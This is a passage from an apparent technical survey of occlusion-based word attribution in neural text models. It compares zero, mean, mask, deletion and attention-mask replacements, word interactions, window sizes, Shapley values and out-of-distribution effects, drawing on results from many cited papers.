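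A second derivation separates these effects. Let $\mu_d$ be the average of dimension $d$ and $A_d$ the column of the first-layer matrix that multiplies it. Zeroing the dimension subtracts

$$A_d x_d = A_d \mu_d + A_d (x_d - \mu_d)$$

from the input to the hidden units. The first term is the same for every word, so subtracting it amounts to changing the layer's bias. Only the second term distinguishes one word from another, and replacing the dimension with its average removes only that term. If a coordinate always lies between 2.9 and 3.1, it says almost nothing about which word is present, but zeroing it could still ruin the predictions. Retraining without the dimension avoids this problem because the biases can adjust.

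Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024) studied an extreme case in *Massive Activations in Large Language Models*. A few values in the hidden states of LLaMA2-7B are enormous, and they occur at particular tokens such as the first one. The largest averaged about 2,557, with a standard deviation of 141. Setting just four such values to zero lowered average accuracy on five benchmarks from 68.95 to 36.75 per cent. Setting them to their averages left accuracy at 68.94 per cent, which shows that they carry hardly any information about the text, even though the model depends on them.

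Owen, Chowdhury and colleagues (2025), in *A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs*, repeated the comparison on more models. They measured perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts a text better. Zeroing raised perplexity from 4.99 to about 26 million in Mistral-7B, but only from 5.49 to 5.52 in Gemma-3-12B. Substituting average values did no noticeable harm in either model. They found no reliable way to tell in advance which models zeroing would damage.

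For ordinary hidden units, the choice between replacing activations with zero and replacing them with an average can matter much less. In *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units*, Kryvosheieva, de Varda and colleagues (2025) disabled the 1 per cent of units that responded most strongly to each of 67 grammatical phenomena. In five of seven models, the accuracy losses from the two replacements had correlations of 0.988 to 0.999. Average activations in those models were close to zero, so the two replacements were nearly the same. In GPT-2, where averages were often far from zero, the correlation was only 0.541. However, the researchers describe the average as taken over all units and layers, so it may not suit a unit whose own average is very different.

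*On the importance of single directions for generalization* (2018) found that zeroing features in image classifiers did significantly less damage than setting them to their averages. This is probably because many features in such networks are exactly zero for most images, so zero is a more typical value than the average. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (2024) includes a method that searches for the best constant instead of assuming it is zero or the average.

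An average also depends on the texts used to compute it. Common words make up most of running text, so GloVe's dimension 31 should have a higher average there than over a vocabulary list that counts each word once. Using averages doesn't solve the rotation problem, because each coordinate's score still depends on the choice of axes.

### Dimension scores and word scores

It might seem that the scores of a word's dimensions should add up to the score of the word. In a linear model they do, but a single tanh unit is enough to break the rule. Take the word with the embedding (2, 2) again, and let the output be

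$$f(x) = \tanh(x_1 + x_2 + b)$$

The table compares two values of the bias $b$. All scores are differences in this output for the one word.

| Bias | Original output | Score of each dimension | Sum of the two | Score of the whole word |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.999 | 0.035 | 0.071 | 0.999 |
| −3 | 0.762 | 1.523 | 3.046 | 1.757 |

With a bias of 0, either number alone almost saturates the tanh function, so zeroing one barely changes the output and both dimensions look unimportant. With a bias of −3, the output is positive only when both numbers are present. Zeroing either one causes most of the fall that zeroing both would cause, so adding the two effects counts much of that fall twice.

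Rotating this embedding by 45 degrees, and adjusting the weights to match, leaves only its first dimension nonzero. That dimension then scores 0.999 or 1.757 and the second scores 0, so the scores add up exactly to the score for zeroing the whole word.

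## Choosing the occlusion unit: subwords, words, phrases

A classifier may rely on several words together, and scores for single words can then miss their combined effect or count it twice. Suppose a classifier outputs 1 for a positive review and 0 otherwise, and a review has two relevant words, A and B. If either word is enough for a positive output, zeroing one changes nothing because the other remains. If the classifier needs both, as it might with "not bad", zeroing either one lowers the output to 0, so each word scores 1. Zeroing the pair lowers the output from 1 to 0 in both cases.

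| What the classifier needs | Score of A | Score of B | Score of the pair | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Either word | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Both words | 1 | 1 | 1 | −1 |

The last column is the pair's score minus the two single scores:

$$I_{AB} = R_{AB} - R_A - R_B$$

A positive interaction means that the words can substitute for each other, and a negative one means that they depend on each other. The interaction is always 0 in a linear classifier. Some papers measure the effect of adding words instead of removing them, which reverses the sign.

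Suppose the review is "moving, funny and never dull", and a two-class LSTM gives "positive" log-odds of 4.0. Zeroing some of the words might give these results:

| Zeroed words | Log-odds afterwards | Score |
|---|---|---|
| moving | 3.6 | 0.4 |
| funny | 3.5 | 0.5 |
| moving, funny | 1.0 | 3.0 |
| never | 0.5 | 3.5 |
| dull | 2.8 | 1.2 |
| never, dull | 3.2 | 0.8 |

"Moving" and "funny" each score low when zeroed separately, but together they account for most of the log-odds, with an interaction of 2.1. "Never" and "dull" have an interaction of −3.9. "Never" gets the highest single score because zeroing it leaves "dull", which counts against the film, although the whole phrase "never dull" contributes only 0.8. "Dull" also gets a positive score, because zeroing it leaves "never", which this LSTM treats as mildly negative.

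Both patterns occur in real classifiers. *SPEX* (Kang, Butler and colleagues, 2025) uses the sentence "Her acting never fails to impress", where methods that score words separately give positive scores to both "never" and "fails". *Double Trouble* (2021) gives an example of redundancy from the treebank, "Enormously entertaining for moviegoers of any age." Removing any single word leaves the label "positive" with a confidence of 1.0, so no word has a noticeable probability difference.

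Testing every pair of words takes many more runs than testing each word alone. A 20-word sentence has 190 pairs, and a 500-word review has 124,750. Occluding only neighbouring words together takes far fewer runs, but the user has to choose how many words to occlude at once.

### How many neighbouring words to occlude

Poerner and colleagues compared windows of one, three and seven words. To score a word with a window of $N$ words, they zeroed each of the $N$ windows that contain it, one at a time, and averaged the logit differences:

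$$R_t^{(N)} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}\Big[f_c(x) - f_c\big(x_{[t-N+j,\,\dots,\,t+j-1\,=\,0]}\big)\Big]$$

They also tried deleting the windows, and compared the results with those of other attribution methods in two tests that need no human annotation.

For the hybrid document test, Poerner and colleagues used two test collections, Yelp reviews with two classes and newsgroup posts with 20 topics. They shuffled the sentences within each collection, joined them ten at a time and had a network classify each mixture. A method scores a hit if its highest-scoring word for the predicted class comes from a document with that label. If the network labels a mixture of Yelp sentences positive, for example, the top word should come from a positive review. They discarded any mixture whose predicted class matched none of its sentences, which removed fewer than 0.1 per cent of the Yelp mixtures but 14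 to 20 per cent of the newsgroup ones.

In the agreement test, a network reads a Wikipedia sentence up to the verb and predicts whether the verb will be singular or plural. In "the link provided by the editor above encourages", the verb agrees with "link", so a method's result counts as a hit only if "link" gets the highest score. The figures below cover sentences where the network predicted the right form.

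These are the hit rates for LSTMs, in per cent:

| Method | Yelp mixtures | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Zeroing 1 word | 74 | 86 |
| Zeroing 3 words | 93 | 71 |
| Zeroing 7 words | 93 | 63 |
| Deleting 1 word | 85 | 79 |
| Deleting 3 words | 89 | 73 |
| Deleting 7 words | 91 | 66 |
| Layer-wise relevance propagation | 91 | 86 |
| Random word | 70 | 27 |
| Last word before the verb | – | 66 |

Zeroing one word at a time is hardly better than choosing at random on Yelp, but it ties for the best result in the table on the agreement task. Zeroing seven words at a time works better on Yelp than on agreement, where it does worse than always picking the last word.

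Wide windows help on Yelp partly because ten sentences usually contain several signs of sentiment, so losing one word may hardly affect the logit. Poerner and colleagues cite earlier findings that occlusion methods lose sensitivity when there are more relevant words than the window covers. But even a seven-word window can't cover praise spread over ten sentences, so some of the gain may come from averaging several runs, which smooths out odd responses to zeroing single words.

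Wide windows also blur the scores. This does little harm on Yelp, where any word from a suitable sentence counts as a hit, but in the agreement test only one word is correct. Suppose only the subject matters, and zeroing it lowers the logit by 1. With one-word windows, the subject scores 1 and its neighbours score 0. With seven-word windows, the subject still scores 1, but six of the seven windows containing an adjacent word also contain the subject, so that word scores 6/7, or about 0.86. The subject's lead shrinks from 1 to 0.14, and a small effect from another word can overturn it.

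For single words, the better occlusion method also depends on the task, with deletion doing better on Yelp and zeroing on agreement. Poerner and colleagues suggest that deletion disturbs the grammar of a sentence too much, while a vector of zeros preserves the word's position.

The results for other networks are less regular. Poerner and colleagues also tested gated recurrent units (GRUs), a convolutional network and two quasi-recurrent networks, which combine gates with convolution over five-word windows. The table gives the hit rates for zeroing one, three and seven words.

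| Network | Yelp mixtures | Newsgroup mixtures | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 74, 93, 93 | 60, 74, 74 | 86, 71, 63 |
| GRU | 80, 92, 92 | 78, 78, 78 | 91, 74, 64 |
| Quasi-LSTM | 84, 85, 90 | 77, 74, 77 | 86, 72, 65 |
| Quasi-GRU | 71, 61, 77 | 73, 63, 62 | 85, 73, 65 |
| Convolutional network | 61, 59, 70 | 82, 76, 84 | – |
| Random word | 66 to 70 | 19 to 22 | 27 |

One word is the best window size for agreement in every network tested, but no single size is best for the mixtures. The convolutional network's results on Yelp are close to chance, and two are below it. This may be partly because the occlusion scores use the predicted class's logit. With two classes, evidence can also affect the prediction through the other class's logit, and the scores could miss it. Poerner and colleagues give this explanation for the modest Yelp results of two other methods that use the same logit.

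The tests are imperfect. A positive review can contain a negative sentence, and in "few if any events in history are", the word "few" is a reasonable clue to the plural although it isn't the subject. Poerner and colleagues therefore trust comparisons between methods more than the absolute figures. Layer-wise relevance propagation did well on both tasks with LSTMs, and it has the practical advantage of having no window size to choose.

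### Phrases that disagree with the review

A fixed window can also cut a phrase in half. Murdoch and colleagues scored whole phrases in LSTMs and compared zeroing with their own method, contextual decomposition, which keeps all the words in the text. At every step, contextual decomposition splits the memory and the hidden state into a part that comes from the phrase alone and a part that involves other words. The phrase's score is its part of the final hidden state multiplied by the class weights.

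For one test, Murdoch and colleagues searched the treebank for reviews containing a phrase with the opposite sentiment, between one third and two thirds as long as the review. One negative review opens by praising the actress Robin Tunney's looks and acting, "but it gets harder and harder to understand her choices". A method does well in this test if it gives the positive phrases clearly higher scores than the negative ones. They measured the gap with the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic, which is 0 when two sets of scores have the same distribution and 1 when they don't overlap at all. Contextual decomposition reached 0.74, a gradient method 0.61, zeroing 0.58 and integrated gradients 0.33.

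A similar test used short Yelp phrases such as "not worth the time", a negative phrase that contains a positive part, "worth the time". Zeroing gave positive parts of negative phrases nearly the same distribution of scores as negative parts of positive phrases.

Both tests, like the complaint about "favorite", judge a score by what the phrase expresses on its own, not by its effect on the prediction. If the LSTM treats everything before "but" as a concession, removing the praise for Robin Tunney might leave the output almost unchanged, so a score near 0 would be correct.

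Another of their tests suits occlusion better. They took phrases such as "isn't a bad film" and "isn't very interesting" and calculated an interaction by subtracting the scores of the negation and the negated words from the score of the whole phrase. Of the methods they compared, only zeroing and contextual decomposition can be used to calculate this interaction. Contextual decomposition clearly separated negated phrases with a positive meaning from those with a negative one, while zeroing separated them only partly, with many scores overlapping around 0.

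*Towards Hierarchical Importance Attribution* (2019) proposes a way to make a phrase's occlusion score depend less on the rest of the sentence. The method replaces the words around the phrase with sampled ones, occludes the phrase in each new version and averages the changes in prediction. The average better reflects the phrase's usual effect on the classifier, which is what Murdoch and colleagues wanted the score for "favorite" to do. But it explains the original prediction less directly, because most of the runs use other sentences.

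### Removing the least important word again and again

A low score means only that the prediction survives when that word alone is removed. *Pathologies of Neural Models Make Interpretations Difficult* tests what happens when other words are removed too, using the procedure that shrank a sentence to "dancing". The procedure repeatedly removes the lowest-scoring word and recalculates the scores, stopping before the prediction would change. To find the shortest remnant, the researchers also tried removing other low-scoring words, with up to five candidates at each step. They estimated the scores with gradients to save time, and report that this selected the same words as leaving each one out.

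Questions for a reading comprehension model shrank to 2.3 words on average. One model correctly answered "What did Tesla spend Astor's money on?" even when only "did" was left of the question, and its confidence rose from 0.78 to 0.91. People's score fell from 81 to 32 per cent on the shortened questions. The researchers report similar results for sentiment analysis but give no figures.

The researchers attribute remnants like "did" to overconfidence. The models were never trained to be unsure about fragments, so they can go on giving confident answers after the useful words have gone. In the reading task the paragraph also stayed intact, and the model may have been able to guess a likely answer from it with little help from the question. Redundancy between words doesn't explain these remnants. If either of two words is enough, the procedure can remove one of them, but the other then scores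 1 and stays, so the remnant would still make sense to a reader.

In one example, a paragraph describes where two American football teams practised, and the question asks about the Broncos. "Broncos" was the first word removed, although nobody could answer the question without it. The researchers regard its low score as a correct explanation of a faulty model, because the model gave the same answer without the team's name.

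The scores can change abruptly as words are removed. In a question about a company that won a free advertisement, removing the single lowest-scoring word changed "advertisement" from the most important word to the least important. Highlighting words by their scores suggests that each one makes a fixed contribution, which can't be true here.

The researchers reduced the problem by further training the models to be uncertain about the remnants while still answering normal questions correctly. The average remnant in the reading task grew from 2.3 to 5.0 words, and performance on full questions rose from 77.4 to 78.0 per cent.

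### Shapley values

Shapley values, an idea from game theory, deal with interactions by scoring a word in many different contexts. Imagine restoring the words of an empty review one by one in a random order. A word's Shapley value is the average change in the output when it returns, taken over all possible orders. With $v(S)$ for the output when only the words in the set $S$ are present, and $n$ words in all, it is

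$$\phi_t = \sum_{S \not\ni t} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\big[v(S \cup \{t\}) - v(S)\big]$$

The sum runs over all sets of words that leave out word $t$. One of these sets contains all the other words, and its term is the ordinary occlusion score, weighted by $1/n$. In a seven-word review, the occlusion score has a weight of one seventh in the average.

The output rises from 0 to 1 when the first word is restored if either word is enough, and when the second is restored if the classifier needs both. Each word comes first in half of the orders, so both have a Shapley value of 0.5 in either case. These values correctly add up to 1, but they don't distinguish redundant words from words that depend on each other. Single occlusion scores do, although they add up to 0 for redundant words and 2 for dependent ones.

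With only two words to remove, a word's Shapley value equals its occlusion score plus half the interaction. Keeping the rest of "moving, funny and never dull" fixed, the values are 1.45 for "moving", 1.55 for "funny", 1.55 for "never" and −0.75 for "dull". "Dull" now has a negative value, as most readers would expect, and the values in each pair add up to that pair's score in the table.

Calculating Shapley values exactly requires running the classifier on every subset of the words, which takes $2^n$ runs for $n$ words. A seven-word review needs 128 runs and a 20-word sentence needs 1,048,576, compared with 8 and 21 for occlusion. Practical methods sample the subsets or limit which ones they consider. *SCAR* (2025), which divides the reward for a generated text among its parts, arranges the words in grammatical groups and considers only the combinations that fit those groups. This gives Owen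 values, a variant of Shapley values for players who belong to groups.

Local Shapley values are another shortcut, computed by varying only the units near the one being scored. *Multi-Level Explanations for Generative Language Models* (Monteiro Paes, Wei and colleagues, 2024) compared them with leaving out one unit at a time, using a deletion test in which higher scores are better. Across five combinations of model and dataset, the local Shapley method's largest lead was 2.8 points (21.2 against 18.4), for one model on short news summaries. The two methods tied at 59.9 on question answering. The extra runs therefore gave only a modest improvement.

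Shapley values also rely more heavily on unnatural inputs. The formula gives each subset size the same total weight, so on average half of the other words are missing. The experiments with remnants such as "did" show that a model can respond strangely to fragments, and Shapley values include those responses in their average.

Another approach is to report the interactions themselves, but a 1,000-word text contains more than 166 million groups of up to three words. Kang and colleagues avoid testing them all by assuming that only a few interactions matter, and they choose which words to mask so that they can recover those few from a limited number of runs. On long inputs, their method predicted the model's output on randomly masked texts up to about 20 per cent better than methods that score only single words.

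They also applied it to a puzzle in which a runaway trolley is heading away from five people, so there is no need to pull a lever. GPT-4o mini gave the wrong answer 92.1 per cent of the time. Shapley-based scores highlighted the two occurrences of "trolley", whereas the new method showed that both, together with "pulling" and "lever", pushed the model towards the wrong answer. This combination suggests that the model was responding to the familiar version of the puzzle. The method still needs many runs and can fail if there are many important interactions.

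### Words split into several tokens

Transformers add a smaller unit, the subword token. Their tokenizers keep common words whole and split rarer ones, so "bonehead" might become "bone" and "head". If either piece alone leads to nearly the same prediction as the whole word, occluding one piece at a time gives both a score near 0, as with two redundant words.

Researchers handle split words in several ways. *Perturbed Masking* (2020) masks all the tokens of a word together. *Morphosyntactic probing of multilingual BERT models* (2023) replaces the whole word with a single mask, however many tokens it had, which shifts the positions of the words after it. *Explaining News Bias Detection* (2025) scores the tokens separately and adds up the scores, while *Learning to Explain* (2026) uses the highest token score.

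Adding subword scores to get a word score makes sense for the Shapley-based scores in *Explaining News Bias Detection*, because such scores are meant to sum to the change in output. Occlusion scores need not sum to that change. If a word has two pieces and either is enough for the prediction, occluding one at a time gives each a score of 0, so the sum and the maximum are both 0. If the model needs both pieces, each scores 1, so the maximum is 1 but the sum is 2. Occluding the whole word at once gives 1 in both cases.

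Fine splitting can also make explanations worse across languages. *ICE* (2026) notes that it spreads a word's score over several tokens whose boundaries may not match any meaningful part of the word. But the amount of splitting didn't predict how faithful the explanations were. GPT-2 scored 66 per cent on the paper's faithfulness measure in Hindi, where the tokenizer expanded the text 8.1 times, and 15.8 per cent in French, where it expanded the text 1.8 times.

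### Sentences and passages in long prompts

The prompts of current language models can run to many pages, and a score for every token would be slow to compute and hard to read. Researchers therefore often remove whole sentences or passages. *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows* (2026) gives the usual formula. With $C$ for the context, $X$ for the question and $Y$ for the model's original response, the score of passage $c_i$ is

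$$s_i = \log p(Y \mid C, X) - \log p(Y \mid C \setminus \{c_i\}, X)$$

This is the log-probability version of an occlusion score, with deletion instead of zeroing and a whole response in place of the target class.

Opinions differ on the best unit. *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates* (2026) argues for sentences because a sentence expresses a complete thought, while a token is ambiguous without its context. *TokenShapley* (2025) argues against sentences because a response may use only one of several pieces of information in a sentence. A score for the whole sentence doesn't identify the piece that was used.

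To score a sentence, *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* (2025) averages the scores of its tokens, but notes that methods based on altering the input can alter the whole sentence instead. For occlusion, the two approaches can give different scores because averaging single-token scores misses redundancy within the sentence.

Monteiro Paes and colleagues score the sentences first, then split only the most important ones into phrases or words and score those. For a text of 100 sentences with 20 words each, occluding every word takes 2,001 model runs. Occluding every sentence and then the words of the top three takes 161. The 88 machine learning practitioners they surveyed showed no significant preference between sentence-level explanations and finer ones, so the extra detail may not always be worth the extra runs.

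But the coarse first step can miss important evidence. If two sentences state the same fact, removing either one may leave the response unchanged, and the method would then never look inside them. *TracLLM* (2025) similarly divides a long context into smaller and smaller groups of texts, but scores the groups with Shapley values. It proves that, in an idealized setting, a group containing a relevant text gets a value above 0 whether one such text is enough for the output or the model needs all of them. In that setting, occluding one group at a time would give every relevant group a score of 0 when one relevant text is enough and different groups contain such texts.

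Conversations repeat information too, since an assistant often restates earlier user messages or tool results. *Tokengeist* (Tang, Barke and Agarwal, 2026) scores sentences and then treats each conversation turn as the unit. In its example, an airline's assistant promises a customer a full refund from travel insurance. A single pass over the conversation points to the latest tool result, which only confirms the cancellation. The paper's method repeats the attribution for each earlier assistant turn it finds, which traces the promise back to the customer's remark about a health problem. On the paper's benchmark, this raised the share of original sources found from 11–38 per cent to 82–94 per cent.

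Computing leave-one-out scores faster doesn't solve the problem of redundancy. *Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution* (2026) studies how few model calls are needed to approximate all the scores at once. But if a passage has an exact duplicate elsewhere in the prompt, its true leave-one-out score may be 0, and a perfect approximation would also be 0.

Yuan, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *One Fact, Many Places*, measured how often this happens with long documents. In one report, the number that answers a question appears in two charts and two sentences. Their main experiment used questions that the model answered correctly and whose answers appeared more than once in the pages it was given. They covered either the passage that a benchmark lists as the source or every copy they had found.

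| Model | Still correct with the listed source covered | Still correct with all copies covered |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 86.2% | 31.0% |
| InternVL3-8B | 76.9% | 30.8% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 93.8% | 53.1% |
| Qwen3-4B (text only) | 76.0% | 20.0% |

For 41 to 56 per cent of the answers, covering the listed source made no difference but covering all the copies made the answer wrong. Covering one passage at a time would have missed the model's dependence on the fact. Covering random lines of the same total area changed far fewer answers. The samples are small (25 to 32 questions per model) and contain copies by design. In a broader sample of questions about long documents, about one in five had a copy of the fact outside the listed source.

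Yuan and colleagues also tried ContextCite, which removes many random combinations of passages and fits a linear model to the results. When the listed source had copies, it got about a third of the score it would have had without them, and all the copies together got about as much as a single source normally does. The method divided the credit among them, much as Shapley values do with redundant words.

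Covering every copy of a fact requires finding them all first. Yuan and colleagues used a model to search for passages that state the same fact. Covering the passages it found had 78 per cent of the effect of covering every copy the researchers had marked. Even a complete set would not show which copy the model used. If two passages state the fact, the model can still answer correctly when either one is covered and fail when both are, whichever it used.

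## Choosing what replaces the word: zero vectors, special tokens and deletion

An occlusion score compares a text with an altered copy, so it depends on both the word and what the researcher replaces it with. *Feature Removal Is a Unifying Principle for Model Explanation Methods* (2020) shows that many explanation methods remove features and differ partly in how they do it. *Explaining by Removing* (2020) treats how to remove a feature as a separate choice. It combines several ways of removing features with different ways of summarizing the effect, which gives 80 methods, 68 of them new.

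The simplest replacements are fixed, meaning that they are the same for every word. The table shows the common ones applied to "smartest" in "the smartest bonehead comedy of the summer".

| Replacement | What happens at the position | What the score compares the review with |
|---|---|---|
| Zero vector | Zeros replace the embedding | A text containing an input that belongs to no word |
| Padding token | The filler that evens out text lengths goes in | A text with filler in the middle, where training rarely puts it |
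| Unknown-word token | The token for words outside the vocabulary goes in | A text with an unfamiliar word |
| Mask token | The token that hides words from a masked language model goes in | A text with a word there that the model has to guess |
| Average embedding | The average of many word embeddings goes in | A text with a blend of all words |
| Deletion | The later words move up | "the bonehead comedy of the summer" |
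| Attention mask | The word stays, but other positions get no information from it | A text with a gap |

Some of these replacements are nearly the same. In the sentiment networks that Maheswaranathan and colleagues studied, the average embedding was almost exactly the zero vector. The effect of others depends on the model. An older network with a fixed list of words is trained on the unknown-word token whenever a rare word appears in the training data. But a tokenizer that can build any word from smaller pieces almost never produces that token, so the model has little chance to learn what it means.

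An attention mask is only available in models with attention. *Attention Consistency for LLMs Explanation* (2025) uses one because deleting tokens would shift the positions of later ones and require splitting the text into tokens again. The mask has to apply from the start. *Local Causal Attribution of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) hides an earlier step of a model's reasoning only while the model generates a later one. If $p_j$ is the attention weight on position $j$ and $v_j$ the vector that the model reads from it, hiding position $i$ changes the result of the attention to

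$$a' = \frac{1}{1-p_i}\sum_{j \neq i} p_j v_j$$

If the weights are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, hiding the first step changes the other two weights to 0.6 and 0.4. The paper calls this an approximation because the model computed the vectors for the steps in between while the hidden step was still visible, so those vectors can still contain information from it.

### Evidence and damage

The main objection to fixed replacements has three steps:

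1. The altered text is an out-of-distribution input. Nobody writes reviews with a zero vector or a padding token in the middle.
2. Training shapes a model's outputs on inputs like the training data. Its output on the altered text is a by-product that no example has corrected.
3. The score subtracts this output from the original one, so it mixes the loss of the word's evidence with the model's reaction to damaged text.

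Harbecke and Alt illustrate this with a hypothetical classifier that labels ungrammatical text negative. It correctly labels "It's a masterpiece." positive. Deleting the last word or replacing it with the unknown-word token makes the sentence ungrammatical, so the label becomes negative. The same can happen with the other words, so many words in a positive review look important whether or not they express sentiment. In a negative review, making the sentence ungrammatical doesn't change the label, so even the harshest word can look irrelevant.

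Suppose the classifier gives the correct label log-odds of 4 in each of two reviews. "Masterpiece" and "mess" each contribute 3 of that, and "a" contributes nothing. Suppose also that any damage to the sentence moves the log-odds by 5 towards "negative".

| Review | Occluded word | Probability of the correct label, original and occluded | Probability difference | Log-odds difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
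| It's a masterpiece. | a | 98.2% and 26.9% | 0.71 | 5 |
| It's a masterpiece. | masterpiece | 98.2% and 1.8% | 0.96 | 8 |
| It's a mess. | a | 98.2% and 99.99% | −0.02 | −5 |
| It's a mess. | mess | 98.2% and 99.8% | −0.02 | −2 |

The probability differences make "a" look nearly as important as "masterpiece" and give "mess" no importance. Individual log-odds differences are also misleading, since "mess" appears to count against the negative label. But in both reviews, the log-odds difference for the sentiment word is 3 higher than for "a", which is exactly the sentiment word's contribution. Comparing a word with a neutral word in the same sentence can therefore cancel out the classifier's reaction to the damage. This works here only because the damage has the same effect at every position. In a real classifier, losing a noun may disturb the sentence much more than losing an adverb.

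Real classifiers don't always behave like the hypothetical one. Harbecke and Alt scored the words of "forced, familiar and thoroughly condescending", which the transformer RoBERTa correctly labelled negative. With deletion, the highest score was 1, meaning that removing a single token completely reversed the prediction, so RoBERTa evidently doesn't treat every damaged sentence as negative. With the unknown-word token, the highest score was only 0.35.

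### The role of chance

Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021) argue in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations* that, for a single trained model, the cause of a change in output is unambiguous. The researcher changed only one thing, so the replacement caused the change. They are answering earlier critics, who complained that nobody can tell whether a fall in performance comes from the missing information or from the unfamiliar input. A model trained on such inputs might have responded differently, but it would have been a different model.

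Hase and colleagues also object that readers misunderstand the scores. People expect an attribution score to reflect what the model learned from its data about a word's value as evidence. On inputs unlike the training data, the output depends heavily on things that readers don't expect to matter, such as the model's design and the random seed, which determines the starting weights and the order of the training examples. They call such explanations "socially misaligned", a term they take from Jacovi and Goldberg.

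Their example is a BERT model trained to classify single words from a sentiment dictionary. If a mask token replaces the word, nothing else is left, so every score is

$$R(\text{word}) = P_c(\text{word}) - P_c(\text{mask})$$

The mask token never occurs in the dictionary, so the training data does not determine the second term. Suppose two copies of the model, trained from different seeds, assign the same probability of being positive to every real word, including 60 per cent to "decent". If one copy assigns the mask token 30 per cent and the other 80, "decent" scores 0.3 in the first and −0.2 in the second. The signs and sizes of the scores are therefore arbitrary, but the ranking of the words is the same in both copies, because each subtracts one constant from every word's probability.

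In a full sentence the effect should be weaker, because the other words still provide familiar evidence. Hase and colleagues acknowledge that random seeds also affect predictions on ordinary text, so the problem is one of degree. *Explanation Bias is a Product* (2025) gives some support to the worry about seeds. It reports that attribution methods can systematically favour certain words or positions, and that the method, model type and random seed can all contribute. More modern models weren't necessarily less biased.

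### Five replacements compared

Hase and colleagues also measured how badly different replacements disturb a model. They trained BERT and RoBERTa classifiers on the two-label version of the Stanford Sentiment Treebank and on SNLI, where the task is to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. They used ten random seeds for each pairing of model and dataset. They then removed a random 20, 50 or 80 per cent of the tokens in five ways: with an attention mask, a mask token, deletion, a zero vector, and an average over words suggested by a language model.

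Each method removed the same tokens, so Hase and colleagues attribute any difference in accuracy to how unfamiliar the altered texts were. The attention mask and the mask token did best. This is the largest lead, in percentage points of accuracy, that the better of the two had over the third-best method:

| | BERT | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|
| SNLI | 1.61 | 5.48 |
| Sentiment Treebank | 2.42 | 4.72 |

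The zero vector was up to 10.45 points worse than the mask token for BERT on the treebank, and deletion was up to 4.72 points worse than the attention mask for RoBERTa. Averaging over suggested words was regularly more than 10 points worse than the best method. Hase and colleagues recommend the attention mask or the mask token for models with ordinary training.

The mask token's advantage makes sense because BERT and RoBERTa were pretrained to predict masked words. An LSTM trained from scratch on reviews has no such token, so the result doesn't carry over to the networks in the earlier studies. The test also removed much more of the text than ordinary occlusion does. Replacing one word of a 20-word sentence removes 5 per cent of it, while Hase and colleagues removed at least 20 per cent.

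Accuracy is also an imperfect measure of unfamiliarity, because the five methods don't leave exactly the same information in the input. Deletion, for example, loses the positions of the missing words, which could explain some of its disadvantage.

### Training on texts with missing words

Hase and colleagues propose to remedy this by adding such texts to the training data. For each example in a training batch, they add a copy that has the same label but keeps only a random 5, 10, 20 or 50 per cent of the tokens. They call this counterfactual training. On six datasets, it lowered accuracy on intact texts by an average of 0.7 percentage points.

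In return, accuracy on texts with missing words rose by up to 22.9 points when Hase and colleagues tested this on SNLI with BERT. They used every replacement except the average over suggested words, which was too slow to use in training. After this training, the choice of replacement hardly mattered, although the attention mask still beat the zero vector by 2.23 points when 80 per cent of the tokens were missing.

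The method is an imperfect fit for occlusion. Its training examples are either intact or missing at least half their tokens, while an occluded text usually lacks only one word and so falls between the two.

*Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models* (Madsen, Reddy and Chandar, 2023) addresses this gap by leaving half of each training batch intact and masking a random share of the tokens, from none to all, in the other half. RoBERTa models trained this way on 16 datasets lost no accuracy on intact text, although training took roughly twice as many passes through the data.

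They also tested the models on texts in which every token was masked. Only the length of such a text remains, so a sensible classifier should do at least as well as one that always predicts the most common label. RoBERTa did worse than that with ordinary training but reached the expected level after masked training.

This result qualifies the case for the mask token. Only about 15 per cent of positions were masked in RoBERTa's original training, and the model probably forgets what masks mean while it is trained to classify intact texts. Madsen, Reddy and Chandar found support for this explanation with a statistical test of whether masked texts produce unusual values inside the model. The values were consistently normal only when the training included masked texts. An ordinarily trained model for yes-or-no questions was a partial exception, and they suspect that its training set of 7,542 examples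 was too small for it to forget the mask token completely.

After masked training, occlusion was consistently more faithful than the gradient methods in their tests. They didn't measure faithfulness for models with ordinary training, because they consider the test invalid when masked texts are out-of-distribution. The results therefore don show whether masked training made occlusion more faithful. Occlusion also had an advantage, since the test masks words too.

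### Correcting the outputs

Retraining a large model is expensive, and often impossible for someone who didn't build it. Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026), in *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*, correct the model's outputs instead. They define missingness bias as a systematic shift in a model's predictions when parts of its input are missing. In their opening example, an image classifier correctly detects a tumour in a brain scan, but labels the scan "healthy" after they black out irrelevant parts, although the tumour is still visible.

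They measure the shift by comparing how often the model predicts each class before and after the removal. With $p_c$ for the share of intact inputs that the model assigns to class $c$, and $q_c$ for the share of altered inputs, the bias is

$$\sum_c q_c \log \frac{q_c}{p_c}$$

which is zero if the shares stay the same. This measure has weaknesses in both directions. If ten reviews switch from positive to negative and ten others switch back the other way, the bias is zero despite twenty changed predictions. And a model may be right to shift. Suppose 60 per cent of reviews are negative. With nearly all the words gone, the best answer is always "negative", which gives a bias of $\log(1/0.6)$, or about 0.51, even though the model is behaving sensibly.

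The correction, MCal, leaves the model untouched and adds a small linear step after it. If $z$ is the list of logits, the corrected logits are

$$z' = Wz + b$$

Sridhar and colleagues choose $W$ and $b$ so that the corrected prediction for an altered input matches the model's original prediction for the unaltered input. With four classes, they fit only 20 numbers. They tested MCal on medical data, including exam questions for Llama-3.1-8B in which they replaced up to 90 per cent of the words with the string "UNKWORDS". Across images, text and tables, MCal was competitive with retraining and often better. Deleting the words instead of replacing them gave inconsistent results.

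For occlusion, it matters how the correction is applied. If a researcher uses the same $W$ and $b$ for the original and the occluded text, the corrected logit differences are

$$(Wz_{\text{original}} + b) - (Wz_{\text{occluded}} + b) = W(z_{\text{original}} - z_{\text{occluded}})$$

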